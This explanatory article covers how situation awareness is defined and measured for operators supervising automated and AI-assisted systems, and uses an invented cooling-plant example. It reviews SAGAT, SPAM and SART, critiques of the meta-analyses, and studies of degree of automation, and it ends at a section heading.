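# Measuring operators' situation awareness when automation and AI do part of the work

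## What is situation awareness, and how does automation change what an operator needs to know?

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's knowledge of what is happening in a changing system, what it means and what will happen next. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, apply the term to pilots, air traffic controllers, surgeons, soldiers and control-room crews. US fighter crews reportedly used the phrase long before researchers did. *State-of-Science*, a review of the field by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, found hardly any printed use of the phrase before the late 1980s. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, began to publish on it at that time.

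Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness is still the most popular, and the National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a chapter of advice to the US military, starts from it. The definition has three levels. Level 1 is perception of the relevant elements of one's surroundings, within some bounds of space and time. Level 2 is comprehension of what those elements mean. Level 3 is projection of "their status in the near future".

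In an invented example with illustrative figures, one operator supervises a factory's cooling plant from a screen. Pumps send chilled water around the factory, and a tank holds the reserve. If the tank falls below 40%, the pumps start to draw air and the cooling fails. An AI system combines readings from many sensors into a single picture, diagnoses faults and moves the valves, including the one that refills the tank. The tank's level sensor has drifted over several weeks and now reads too high. The screen shows 62%, but the tank is at 48% and a leak is draining it by one percentage point a minute.

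An operator with good SA would know that the tank is at 48% and falling (level 1), that a leak is emptying it while the refill valve stays shut (level 2), and that the pumps will draw air in eight minutes (level 3). An operator who relies on the screen sees 62%, assumes ordinary demand is causing the fall, and expects to have 22 minutes. *NLP-Based Approach for Predicting HMI State Sequences Towards Monitoring Operator Situational Awareness*, a paper on process control, describes SA as the match between the operator's mental picture and the actual state of the process. By that standard, the second operator's SA is poor because the displayed level is wrong, even though the operator read the screen and did the arithmetic correctly.

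An operator can understand a situation well without keeping every detail in mind, though. Stanton and colleagues point out that experts tend to have less detailed mental representations than novices, because they group details into larger patterns. An experienced operator might not know the level to the nearest percent but still know that little reserve and little time remain.

Workload, the effort that a task demands, differs from SA. Both can be low at once, since an operator with nothing to do may have no idea what the plant is doing. Kaber and Endsley (2004), as summarised in the National Academies' *Human-AI Team Interaction* (2022), found that the amount of the task that the automation did mainly affected SA, while the share of time under automated control mainly affected workload. Trust also differs from SA because it is an attitude to the machine rather than knowledge of the tank.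 It matters to SA because it affects what operators pay attention to, and an operator who trusts the level estimate has less reason to check it.

Performance, finally, is what the person and the machine achieve, and it does not always match the operator's SA. A routine refill might keep the cooling working before anyone has noticed the leak, while an operator who knows all about the leak might have no means of stopping it in time. The National Academies cite a review in which Endsley found 47 studies where SA predicted performance. The link is therefore a common finding, but this count does not show how often researchers looked for it and did not find it. It is also circular to infer from a bad outcome that the operator lost SA, and then to explain the outcome by that loss. Researchers therefore measure SA separately, by questioning operators during a frozen simulation (SAGAT) or during the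 work itself (SPAM), or by asking for self-ratings afterwards (SART).

When several people run a system, team SA is the degree to which each member has the SA their job requires. Shared SA is the degree to which members who need the same information have the same understanding of it. A control-room operator and a technician at the tank both need to know the tank's level, but only the technician needs to know which flange is dripping.

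A rival school places SA in the whole system of people and equipment. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, give the example of a handheld gas analyser that registers toxic fumes, a fire-fighter who reads the meter and decides to leave, and a commander who sees the fire-fighter pause in a doorway and pulls the crew out. On this view, each has different information about the situation, and they need not all have the same information. Whether an instrument can have awareness remains controversial. The dispute matters less for assessing an operator, because the plant's data can include the correct tank level without the person who has to act on it knowing it.

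### Stages and degrees of automation

Automation takes over parts of the work by which an operator used to build that picture. The usual scheme for describing this, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, divides what a machine can do into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out (as described in MITRE's *Lessons Lost Automation in Aviation Definition of Automation*). In the cooling plant, these are reading the sensors, merging the readings and diagnosing faults, deciding on a refill, and moving the valve. Researchers still sort new AI tools this way. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a 2026 review of tools that check patients' drug lists, matches collecting the medication history, finding discrepancies and resolving them to the first three functions.

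Within each stage, the machine can have more or less authority. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey study of automation in judging, describes this range for information gathering. At the lowest level, the computer gathers and displays the data and offers filters. At the highest, it gathers, filters and prioritises the data without showing any of it to the person. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* uses a ten-point scale for choosing and acting. At 1, the person does everything. At 4, the machine proposes an action and the person is free to choose another. At 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at 10, it decides and acts alone.

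The degree of automation combines how many stages the machine covers with how much authority it has within each. It ranks machines but has no unit. A machine that does everything another does and more has the higher degree. If one machine has more authority in analysis and another has more in action, the scale can't rank them.

Four familiar kinds of system show how this works. The last is an AI agent, an AI system that takes its own actions to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction.

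| System | Gathers information | Analyses it | Chooses an action | Carries it out | Left to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level alarm | One sensor | Compares with a fixed threshold | No | No | Finding the cause and dealing with it |
| Diagnostic model | Many sensors | Names a probable fault | No, or only suggests | No | Judging the diagnosis, deciding, acting |
| Autopilot | Flight instruments | Compares flight path with target | Yes, to hold the target | Yes | Setting targets and modes, noticing when they no longer fit |
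| AI agent | Whatever sources it can reach | Yes | Yes, over many steps | Yes | Setting the goal, approving some steps, stopping it |

The alarm has the lowest degree of automation and the agent has the highest. The diagnostic model and the autopilot are harder to rank, because the autopilot reaches the later stages while the diagnostic model does the more demanding analysis. The AI in the cooling plant covers all four stages, and an operator can overrule it.

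Regulators use coarser scales. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts AI by the role of the human user. Level 0 covers automated information work with no link to a decision, and Level 1 covers assistance to a person. At Level 2 the system makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with limited or no human intervention in real time. The diagnostic model would fall under Level 1 and the cooling plant's AI under Level 2. An agent could fall under either Level 2 or 3, depending on how closely a person supervises it.

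Critics cited by the National Academies object that such scales assume a fixed division of labour and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley reply that the levels can shift from moment to moment, and that designers have to decide who does what in any case. The scales are useful for measuring SA because they identify which part of the picture of the situation the operator no longer builds personally.

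An operator running a plant manually needs to know only the plant. With the AI in place, the operator also needs to know which sensors feed the 62% figure, whether their data is sound, what the AI is currently using the refill valve to achieve, and whose job it is to respond if the level falls. The National Academies recommend research on SA that covers an AI system's status, goals, assignments, confidence and projected actions, and the validity of the underlying data.

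### Getting out of the loop

An operator who has lost track of an automated process is "out of the loop" and poorly placed to take it over. The National Academies attribute this to poor monitoring, poor feedback and low engagement.

Monitoring declines partly because automation is meant to free people for other tasks, which they then take up. Trust in a system that has worked well for months reduces monitoring further. The behaviour varies between settings. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the driving research as mixed, with some studies finding a marked rise in glances away from the road. People also judge their own state poorly. Endsley, in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that the car's autopilot improved their SA, while 45% reported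 more complacency and 21% over-reliance. She thinks both impressions can be partly right, because drivers have more chance to look around at some moments and drift off at others, which makes their SA more variable.

Operators get less feedback when automation controls the process for them. An operator who opens a valve by hand sees the flow respond. The merged display in the cooling plant combines the flow meters and the level sensor into one level, so it may hide a disagreement between them that would have made the operator doubt the reading. In *Five AI paradoxes*, an article in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's journal, Endsley said that workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had trouble seeing and understanding its automated systems before the 2010 disaster.

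Passive processing is the least visible of these causes. An operator who infers a leak from pressures and flows has to work out how the readings are connected, and this builds a mental model the operator can use to predict what happens next. Reading "no fault detected" gives the operator the conclusion without those connections, and paying closer attention to the screen does not supply them.

Most of the experimental evidence points to lower SA under heavier automation, and accidents show how serious the consequences can be. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a study of large airlines that counted 26 accidents from 1972 to 2013 in which the crew struggled to understand what the automation was doing. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is an extreme example of what can go wrong when automation hands control back to the crew. According to Stanton and colleagues, ice blocked the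 three tubes that measure airspeed and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not know why it had disconnected, which control inputs would stabilise the aircraft, or that the aircraft had stalled and was descending fast.

The condition is often accompanied by automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. This leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice despite other evidence. The operator who sees 62% and never looks at the flow meters commits an error of omission. Even when people do check, according to *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, they tend to anchor on the system's recommendation and let it guide what information they gather, which makes them more likely to confirm it. The operator's second opinion is then less independent than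 it appears.

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes that the automation is in a different operating mode from the one it is in. Suppose that the cooling plant's AI normally refills the tank automatically but keeps the valve shut in maintenance mode, and that someone on the night shift selected that mode. The day operator sees the level fall and expects a refill. Every reading on the screen could be accurate, but the operator's projection is wrong because it assumes the rules of the normal mode. The kinds of automation failure listed by a speaker at a 2021 National Academies event included broken hardware, faulty software, and cases like this one, in which the machine does not perform as the person expects because the person has the wrong mental model, or working idea, of what it is doing.

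### What learned systems add

Rule-based automation can cause all of these problems. AI systems that learn from data make the machine itself harder to know.

An engineer can open the logic of a conventional controller and find the line that opens the refill valve when the tank falls below a set level. The AI that estimates the tank level has no such line, because training fitted it to past records of levels, flows and pump readings. Endsley notes that even developers often do not know which features such a system relies on. Operators have to form their idea of how it works from experience. She cites research that found people readily adopt very inaccurate ideas of how AI systems work and hold on to them when corrected.

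The AI's errors are also hard to foresee. EASA observes that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a learned system, as they would for conventional software, and that the system may be sensitive to changes in operating context or data quality. If the cooling plant's training records contain no slowly drifting sensor, the AI might discount the drift or follow it to 62%, and nobody can look up which it will do. The resulting error may not be obvious, because 62% is an ordinary level for a tank, whereas a dead sensor often gives an impossible value or a flat line.

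Some of Endsley's 2023 remarks on how little AI could do are already out of date. But her argument implies that greater capability makes AI harder to oversee, because a system that handles more situations gives people fewer reasons to check it and is no easier to understand.

Operators also need to know when the system's behavior has changed. Some systems keep learning in service, and others change when the supplier installs a new version. Endsley warns that users may not notice such changes, and she wants refresher training to cover them. For example, if an operator learned last year that the tank estimate runs a little low and has mentally added a few points ever since, an update could mean that the correction now goes in the wrong direction.

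## How is situation awareness measured today, and how good are the measures?

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, combined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 primary studies. They counted 38 tools for measuring SA and sorted them into four groups. In probing techniques, an experimenter asks operators questions about the situation and marks the answers right or wrong. In self-ratings, operators judge their own awareness. In observer ratings, an expert watches operators work and judges their awareness. Physiological metrics, such as eye movements, brain activity and heart rate, are only a proxy for SA.

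Researchers have used 26 of the 38 tools with healthcare staff, nine with pilots and six with drivers. Of the 25 tools whose setting the reviews report, they have used 21 in simulations and 12 in real work. Moens and colleagues recommend one probing technique, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), as current best practice.

### SAGAT step by step

Endsley designed SAGAT for military pilots, and researchers have since adapted it to air traffic control, nuclear control rooms and emergency medicine. SAGAT normally requires a simulator, because the experimenter must be able to stop the action and know the correct answer to every question.

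The analysts first establish what an operator needs to know. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, they use expert interviews, questionnaires and a goal-directed task analysis, which breaks the job into goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision requires. In the cooling plant, one goal is to keep the pumps supplied with water. One decision for that goal is whether to open the refill valve by hand, which depends on the tank's level, why it is changing and how much time is left. This analysis takes a lot of expert time. Moens and colleagues add that the published instructions are mostly conceptual and leave ambiguities, so two analysts might produce different lists of the information an operator needs for the same job.

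The analysts then turn the information needs into probes. Drawing on published protocols, Moens and colleagues advise about 10 to 15 probes per freeze, spread over perception, comprehension and projection. A probe's wording can itself give the operator information. For example, "What is causing the change in the tank's level?" reveals less than "Is the tank leaking?", which would suggest a leak to an operator who had not thought of one.

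Operators do three to five practice trials before the test. During the test, the simulation stops at an unannounced moment, the displays go blank and the operators answer questions from memory. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into the scenario, so that operators have time to build up a picture of the situation. Later freezes should come at random intervals of three to six minutes, because operators who can predict a freeze can memorise the main readings just before it. Each scenario should have at least two or three freezes, and none should last more than two minutes, which allows eight seconds per answer if there are 15 questions.

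Suppose a freeze comes when the tank is at 48% but the screen shows 62%. One operator has relied on the screen. Another has noticed that the flow meters do not fit the displayed level, and suspects a leak. The table shows how each would score on three probes, one for each level of situation awareness. All figures are illustrative.

| Level of SA | Probe | True answer | Counts as correct | Operator who relied on the screen | Operator who compared the flow meters |
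|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | What is the tank's level? | 48% | 43–53% | 62% (wrong) | 51% (right) |
| 2, comprehension | What is causing the change in the tank's level? | A leak | A leak | Ordinary demand (wrong) | A leak (right) |
| 3, projection | If nobody acts, how many minutes remain before the pumps draw air? | 8 | 5–11 | 22 (wrong) | 15 (wrong) |

The first operator gets none right. The second gets two right, and the pattern of answers shows that this operator knows about the leak but underestimates how fast it is draining the tank.

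The result depends on the tolerance bands, the ranges within which an answer counts as correct. If the band for the tank's level were 15 points either way, an answer of 62% would pass and the probe would no longer distinguish the two operators. If it were one point either way, both would fail, although the second operator's 51% is close enough for any practical purpose. A sensible band counts an answer as wrong when the error is large enough to change what the operator ought to do. Setting the bands and choosing the probes both take judgement, so the marking is objective only after someone has made those choices.

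Researchers usually calculate the share of correct answers for each probe or each level and compare it between groups of operators or between designs. Moens and colleagues advise against adding the levels together. For example, operators with an old display might answer 80% of perception probes, 60% of comprehension probes and 40% of projection probes correctly, while those with a new display answer 60% correctly at all three levels. With equal numbers of probes at each level, the total score is the same for both displays, which hides that the new display makes perception worse and projection better. Scores for a single operator are also imprecise. With three freezes, an operator answers the same probe at most three times, so the score on that probe can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

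Studies often depart from this protocol. *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training for situational awareness* (2026), a study of trauma care, froze the scenario at fixed points 3, 7 and 11 minutes in and added 17 answers into one score. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, a flight-simulator study, asked participants 38 questions over six predefined freezes of up to five minutes each and also combined the answers into one score. Such a score can show that training helped overall, but not whether people got better at reading the instruments or at thinking ahead.

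Experimenters can't pause a working plant or a battle exercise in the field to question people. Salmon and colleagues describe two attempts to solve this problem in infantry exercises. In the "St Peter technique", experimenters question soldiers who have just been "killed". This skews the sample, because soldiers with poor SA may be the most likely to be "killed". In the "Angel of Death technique", experimenters pick soldiers at random, declare them dead and question them. This removes the bias but takes people out of the exercise.

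### SPAM, SART and observer ratings

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso and colleagues published in 1998 for air traffic controllers, measures SA without freezing the task. As Salmon and colleagues describe it, a telephone rings while the controller is working with all the displays visible. The time the controller takes to pick up indicates workload. The experimenter then asks a question, such as which of two aircraft is higher, and the time the controller takes to answer correctly indicates SA.

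The same operator can do well on SPAM and poorly on SAGAT. For example, an operator who does not remember a tank's level but knows exactly where to look it up would fail a SAGAT probe but answer a SPAM question in two seconds. SPAM may therefore be fairer to experienced operators, who tend to keep less detail in their heads.

But an operator can be slow to answer for reasons other than poor SA. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) is the main comparison of the two methods and covers 243 studies. Endsley found that SPAM scores were confounded with workload and that people traded accuracy against speed. Operators can also put off a question until they are less busy, so SPAM undersamples the hectic moments when SA is most at risk. The question may also be a clue, since an operator asked about the flow into the tank may look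 at the flow meters for the first time that day and discover the leak.

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate ten aspects of their experience from 1 to 7 after the task, but answer no questions about the state of the plant. The ten aspects include how familiar, complex and changeable the situation was, how much information they had and how good it was, and how much mental capacity they had to spare. In a shorter version, operators rate only the demands on their attention, the attention they had available and their understanding. SART is popular largely because it is quick and cheap, works in any field and doesn't interrupt the task.

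Several of the ten items are close to workload questions, and Moens and colleagues report that SART scores correlate with a standard workload questionnaire. The scores also reflect confidence. An operator who believes the 62% on the screen and does not know about the leak has no reason to report poor understanding. Most studies that compared SART with probes found no significant correlation. One experiment also used QUASA, in which operators answer true-or-false probes and say how confident they are of each answer. People with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers but less accurate. This is only one study, but its result is consistent with SART measuring how sure people feel.

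Operators also know how things turned out when they fill in SART. If a routine refill happened to keep the cooling going, they may rate their awareness highly even though they never noticed the leak. If the cooling failed, they may underrate what they knew.

Confidence can still be useful to measure. An operator who is wrong about the tank but unsure will probably check another instrument, while one who is wrong and certain has no reason to. Comparing confidence with accuracy, as QUASA does, can identify the operator who is wrong and certain. SART alone can't, because it has no correct answers to compare with.

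One example of an observer rating is the Situation Awareness Behavioural Rating System (SABARS), in which an expert scores infantry platoon leaders on 28 behaviours, from very poor to very good. Such ratings work in the field, and they suit training because they identify things a person could do better. But an observer sees only behaviour and has to guess what the person knows. An operator who reads the levels out loud and calls a technician looks aware, though another who says nothing may have worked out just as much. People may also follow the rules more closely than usual when they know someone is watching.

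The evidence on observer ratings is mixed. In one study with only 14 participants, SABARS scores correlated with SAGAT scores. In healthcare, where observers rate SA alongside other skills such as teamwork and communication, Moens and colleagues found that the SA ratings were often the least reliable part of the scale. On a widely used scale for anaesthetists, for example, raters agreed least on SA. This makes sense because observers have to infer awareness, whereas they can hear communication directly.

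### Can the measures detect a difference?

An SA measure should detect differences in SA. To test this, Endsley collected studies in which theory predicted a difference, for example between experts and novices or between two levels of automation, and calculated the measure's sensitivity, which is the share of predicted differences it detected.

In Endsley's results, as Moens and colleagues report them, SAGAT detected the predicted difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. The figure was 64% for SPAM and, in Endsley's own summary, 73% for other questions asked in real time. There is much less evidence on the variants of SAGAT. SACRI, which researchers adapted from SAGAT for process control rooms, is the variant closest to the cooling plant. Its sensitivity was 75% across four studies.

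The two SAGAT figures imply a sensitivity of about 79% in the 88 studies that departed from the intended use, 15 points lower than in the studies that used SAGAT as intended. Some of that gap may have nothing to do with how the experimenters ran the freezes, because the definition of "as intended" also included an adequate sample size, and larger samples make any real difference easier to detect.

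The scoring rule raises a more serious problem. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticised Endsley's review, which had already appeared online, for counting a study as a success if at least one of its results was statistically significant. A significant result is one that chance alone would seldom produce, but a study that tests many things has many chances to find one. If a new display has no effect on SA and researchers analyse 12 independent probes separately, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference is 46%. The recommended protocol includes analysis by probe, which is useful for diagnosis, but under this scoring rule it also inflates estimates of sensitivity. Researchers can guard against this by naming in advance the probes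 on which they expect a difference, or by applying a stricter threshold when they test many.

Bakdash and colleagues focused on a different part of the review and did not recalculate the sensitivity figures, so the size of any inflation is unknown. Endsley used the same rule to score SPAM's sensitivity, so the rule could explain SAGAT's lead over SPAM only if the SAGAT studies tended to test more results each than the SPAM studies did.

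The sensitivity figures also leave out false alarms, where a measure shows a difference that does not exist. If theory predicts that a new display will improve SA and SAGAT shows no improvement, counting that study against SAGAT assumes that the theory was correct, but the display may not work. The figures leave out unpublished work too. Moens and colleagues suspect that the probes in published studies are better than those written for everyday use, which would make SAGAT look more sensitive than it is in practice.

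Endsley devised SAGAT and also wrote the main meta-analysis in its favour. Moens and colleagues acknowledge that all the evidence they present for SAGAT's validity comes from two of her reviews, but they think it helps that those reviews summarise more than 200 studies by many researchers in many fields. That range does ease the worry that one laboratory produced all the favourable experiments, but a single reviewer still decided what counted as a success in every study. It seems safe to conclude that SAGAT can detect differences in SA, since so many teams have found them with it. The precise figure of 94% deserves less confidence because it depends on that one reviewer's scoring.

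Agreement with SAGAT is also weak evidence that the other tools are valid. SAGAT follows Endsley's three-level definition closely, and researchers often validate other tools by comparing them with SAGAT or with that definition. A method that measures something different, such as how well a crew shares information, will look poor by this standard even if it measures that well.

### Would the same test give the same result twice?

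Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result under the same conditions. Researchers have rarely checked it for these tools, even though the tools have been in use for over 30 years. Moens and colleagues found no reliability evidence for SPAM, other real-time probes or SART in any of the 14 reviews. One of the reviews looked for evidence of SAGAT's reliability in five studies and found positive but low-quality evidence in two of them.

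Estimates of SAGAT's reliability vary widely. Salmon and colleagues cite an early study in which four fighter pilots flew two sets of simulated missions. The correlations between their scores on the two occasions ranged from 0.92 to 0.99, which is excellent, but the sample was very small. Test designers usually want a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the items in a test agree with one another, of at least 0.70. In a study of nursing students, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.72.

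But a low alpha may be less of a problem for SAGAT than for a personality questionnaire, whose items are all meant to measure the same thing. SAGAT probes ask about different parts of a situation, and an operator may well know the tank's level without knowing which valve is open. Repeating the test on equivalent scenarios would be a better check of reliability. For the cooling plant, that might mean a second run in which a different sensor drifts and a different tank leaks, to see whether the operators who did well the first time do well again.

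### Do the questions disturb the work?

Reviews disagree about whether SAGAT is intrusive. Moens and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to different definitions of intrusion.

If intrusiveness means harm to performance or extra workload, the published counts favour SAGAT. Endsley found such effects in none of the 11 studies that tested SAGAT for them, but in six of the 15 that tested SPAM. This is surprising because SPAM, Durso and colleagues' method, avoids stopping the task. One possible explanation is that operators must keep running the plant while they answer a SPAM question, whereas the simulation is paused during a SAGAT freeze. A study in construction found the opposite, with SPAM less intrusive. Bakdash and colleagues also object that Endsley treated the lack of a significant effect as the lack of any effect. A moderate disturbance can easily go undetected in a small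 study.

Intrusion can also mean a change in SA itself. Critics cited by Moens and colleagues argue that a probe may serve as a reminder and alter what operators recall and consider important. An operator who has just had to explain why the tank's level is changing may look into it after the freeze. Good performance after the freeze would not rule this out, because the freeze may have caused the good performance. The effect is hard to test because SAGAT can't measure what an operator's SA would have been without SAGAT. A partial check would be to vary the number of freezes before a given moment and see whether operators who have had more freezes answer differently. Moens and colleagues list this as a question that still needs research.

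Participants sometimes complain about the interruptions even when their performance does not suffer. In real operations where stopping would be dangerous, operators cannot pause for questions, whatever the effect on performance. Moens and colleagues suggest real-time probes such as SPAM as a feasible alternative there.

### Do people with better SA perform better?

Designers and trainers want to improve SA mainly because they expect better performance to follow. Salmon and colleagues cite a 1990 combat simulation in which pilots who could report an enemy aircraft during a freeze were three times more likely to shoot it down later. In her large review, Endsley found SAGAT and SPAM equally predictive of performance, with average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Moens and colleagues, however, describe SAGAT as the better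 predictor.

Bakdash and colleagues showed that these averages were too high because Endsley had included only the correlations that were significant or nearly so. Her reason was that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". This is reasonable, since knowing the tank's level, for example, has little to do with how promptly an operator fills in the shift log. But she judged relevance by whether the correlation was significant or nearly so, which kept weak relationships from lowering the average.

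Leaving out correlations that were not at least nearly significant raised the average a lot because the studies were small. Bakdash and colleagues re-examined 38 of the 46 papers, which had a median of 24 participants. With 24 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to count as nearly significant on the test Endsley used. The 38 papers reported 241 correlations, and this filter removed 124 of them. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

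Endsley also scored each paper on whether SA predicted performance at all, and gave the full score if a single result was significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that if the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, one test has a 41% chance of being significant. The typical paper reported three correlations per SA measure, which raises the chance of at least one significant result to 79%. A high score was therefore likely even if the relationship was modest.

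Even 0.29 may be too high. In 14 of the papers, Bakdash and colleagues counted 139 further results that the original researchers had evidently tested for but either left out or described only as not significant. These results can't be included in an average because their figures weren't reported.

Bakdash and five co-authors then published a full meta-analysis in 2021, covering 678 correlations between SA and performance from 77 papers, with ten measures of SA. The average correlation was 0.26. An individual result could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60, so people with better SA scores might perform much better in some settings and slightly worse in others. A more recent meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and also found a moderate positive relationship between SA and task performance.

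A correlation of 0.26 means that differences in SA scores account for about 7% of the differences in performance. If both follow a bell curve, then of two operators picked at random, the one with the higher SA score will perform better about 58% of the time, which makes the score a poor basis for choosing between them.

Bakdash and colleagues conclude that the major theories of SA may need revising, and that improving SA may not improve performance by a meaningful amount. But the correlation could also be weak because SA measures are unreliable, since random error in the scores lowers any correlation. If only half the variation in SA scores reflected real differences between people, a true correlation of 0.37 would show up as 0.26. Few researchers have checked the reliability of SA measures, so nobody knows how much of the weakness comes from this. Performance also depends on many things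 besides SA. In sport, for example, one review found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, and suggested that physical ability might be the reason.

These explanations are plausible, but if every strong correlation supports the theory and every weak one shows only that the researchers chose the wrong performance measure, no result could count against the theory. Critics have long complained that claims about SA and performance are hard to disprove for this reason. Endsley has replied that SA makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. Researchers can test that claim if they state their prediction before seeing the data. In the cooling plant, they might predict that operators who answer the tank-level probe correctly will be more likely than those who answer it incorrectly to open the refill valve by hand before the level reaches 40%. If they are not,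 the prediction has failed, even if some other probe correlates with some other outcome.

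## Does awareness fall as machines take over more of the work?

Poor feedback, passive monitoring and misplaced trust are reasons to expect operators to know less as machines do more. The study usually cited as evidence that they do is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues, who found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

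The expected pattern is called the lumberjack effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, explain the name with the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". As long as the machine works, more automation should help the person and machine together perform better with less effort. When the machine fails, they should perform worse than they would with less automation, partly because the operator has lost situation awareness.

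Few of the 18 experiments reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and her co-authors ranked the versions of the system within each experiment from least to most automated, with manual work at the bottom. They then ranked the same versions by their results, counting two as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau, a correlation for ranks, measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if the result rises with every step in automation and −1 if it falls with every step.

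Suppose an experimenter compares three versions of the cooling plant. In the first, the operator does everything; in the second, the AI diagnoses faults; in the third, it also moves the valves. If SA is significantly lower in the third version than in the first two, and does not differ significantly between the first two, tau is −0.82. Tau is the same whether the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 70% or to 20% (illustrative figures). The method therefore measures how consistently a result changes as automation increases, but not by how much.

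The averages across experiments mostly went in the expected directions.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.337 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.242 |
| SA | 11 | −0.294 |

Of the 11 experiments behind the average for SA, five found a fall, four found no significant difference and two found a rise. The average had a p-value of 0.049, just under the customary limit of 0.05, on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction only. A two-tailed test of the same figures gives about 0.10. Even on the one-tailed test, leaving out any one of the five experiments that found a fall makes the average non-significant. Onnasch and her co-authors advised caution about the SA result because so few studies had measured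 SA.

The experiments also measured SA in very different ways. Some used direct measures such as SAGAT or SART. In others, the meta-analysis counted operators' errors of omission, errors of commission and mode confusion as indirect signs of lost SA. An operator who follows the AI's bad advice to keep the refill valve shut may have misread the situation, or may have known the level was falling and trusted the AI to deal with it. Counting such errors as lost SA also makes it less surprising that SA and performance seem to decline together, since both scores then depend partly on what people did.

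### Analysing the situation or choosing what to do

Onnasch and her co-authors thought that most of the harm came when automation went from only gathering or analysing information to also helping choose or carry out an action. Six of their experiments compared these two kinds of automation. In those six, degree of automation had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown, compared with −0.337 overall, and 0.68 with routine performance, compared with 0.509 overall.

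Their explanation was that choosing an action keeps a person mentally involved. People remember things better when they produce them themselves, and an operator whose AI decides whether to refill the tank no longer has to think about its level, the leak and the time left. They concluded that where manual recovery matters, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. But they doubted that any medium degree of automation was free of risk, because each increase seemed to bring some loss when the automation failed.

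There is little evidence for this boundary. Only two of the six experiments tested performance after a breakdown, and both came from a Berlin group that included Onnasch. Only three produced a result for SA; one found a fall and two found no difference. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis about recovery from breakdowns, but these experiments hardly test whether SA drops at the same point.

### A test with professional crews

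Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. Three of those four had a result for SA, and in all three it was zero. The average correlation in the other eight experiments with a result for SA is −0.40, so the effect looks stronger among students than in the whole set.

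Those zero effects are weak evidence that automation doesn't reduce professionals' SA. Endsley has noted that one of the three experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition, so either could easily have missed a real difference. The third tested 20 air traffic controllers but, by her account, did not measure SA. Its zero presumably comes from an indirect sign of the kind described above.

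Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported a more demanding test, in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear power plant. Measured situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

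The experiment took place in 2002 at the Halden project in Norway. Eight three-person crews each used four versions of a computerised procedure system, from manual to highly automated. In each scenario, a crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief valves, and one valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a separate block valve to stop the loss of coolant. A further disturbance, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown, made the stuck valve relevant again.

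The researchers measured SA with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After each scenario, operators rated how important each of eight plant parameters had been, from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). Experts had rated the same parameters in advance. The researchers scored each answer only as agreeing or disagreeing with the experts, and counted more agreement as better SA. They gave the questionnaire after each scenario partly because they worried that freezing the simulation would disturb the operators' work.

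On a questionnaire like this, operators in the cooling plant would rate how much the tank's level, the flow readings and the refill valve had mattered. An operator who believed the displayed 62% could rate the level as very important, agree with every expert and get full marks, but would fail a SAGAT probe about the level, because the tank was actually at 48%.

The result was also less certain than its large effect size suggests. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give a p-value of 0.05 for the overall difference between the four versions and 0.01 for a separate test of a steady upward trend. Judging from the published statistics, the analysis treated about 22 operators as separate cases, although they worked in eight crews whose members experienced the same events together. If answers within crews were correlated, the trend is less certain than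 its p-value implies.

### The argument over the nuclear experiment

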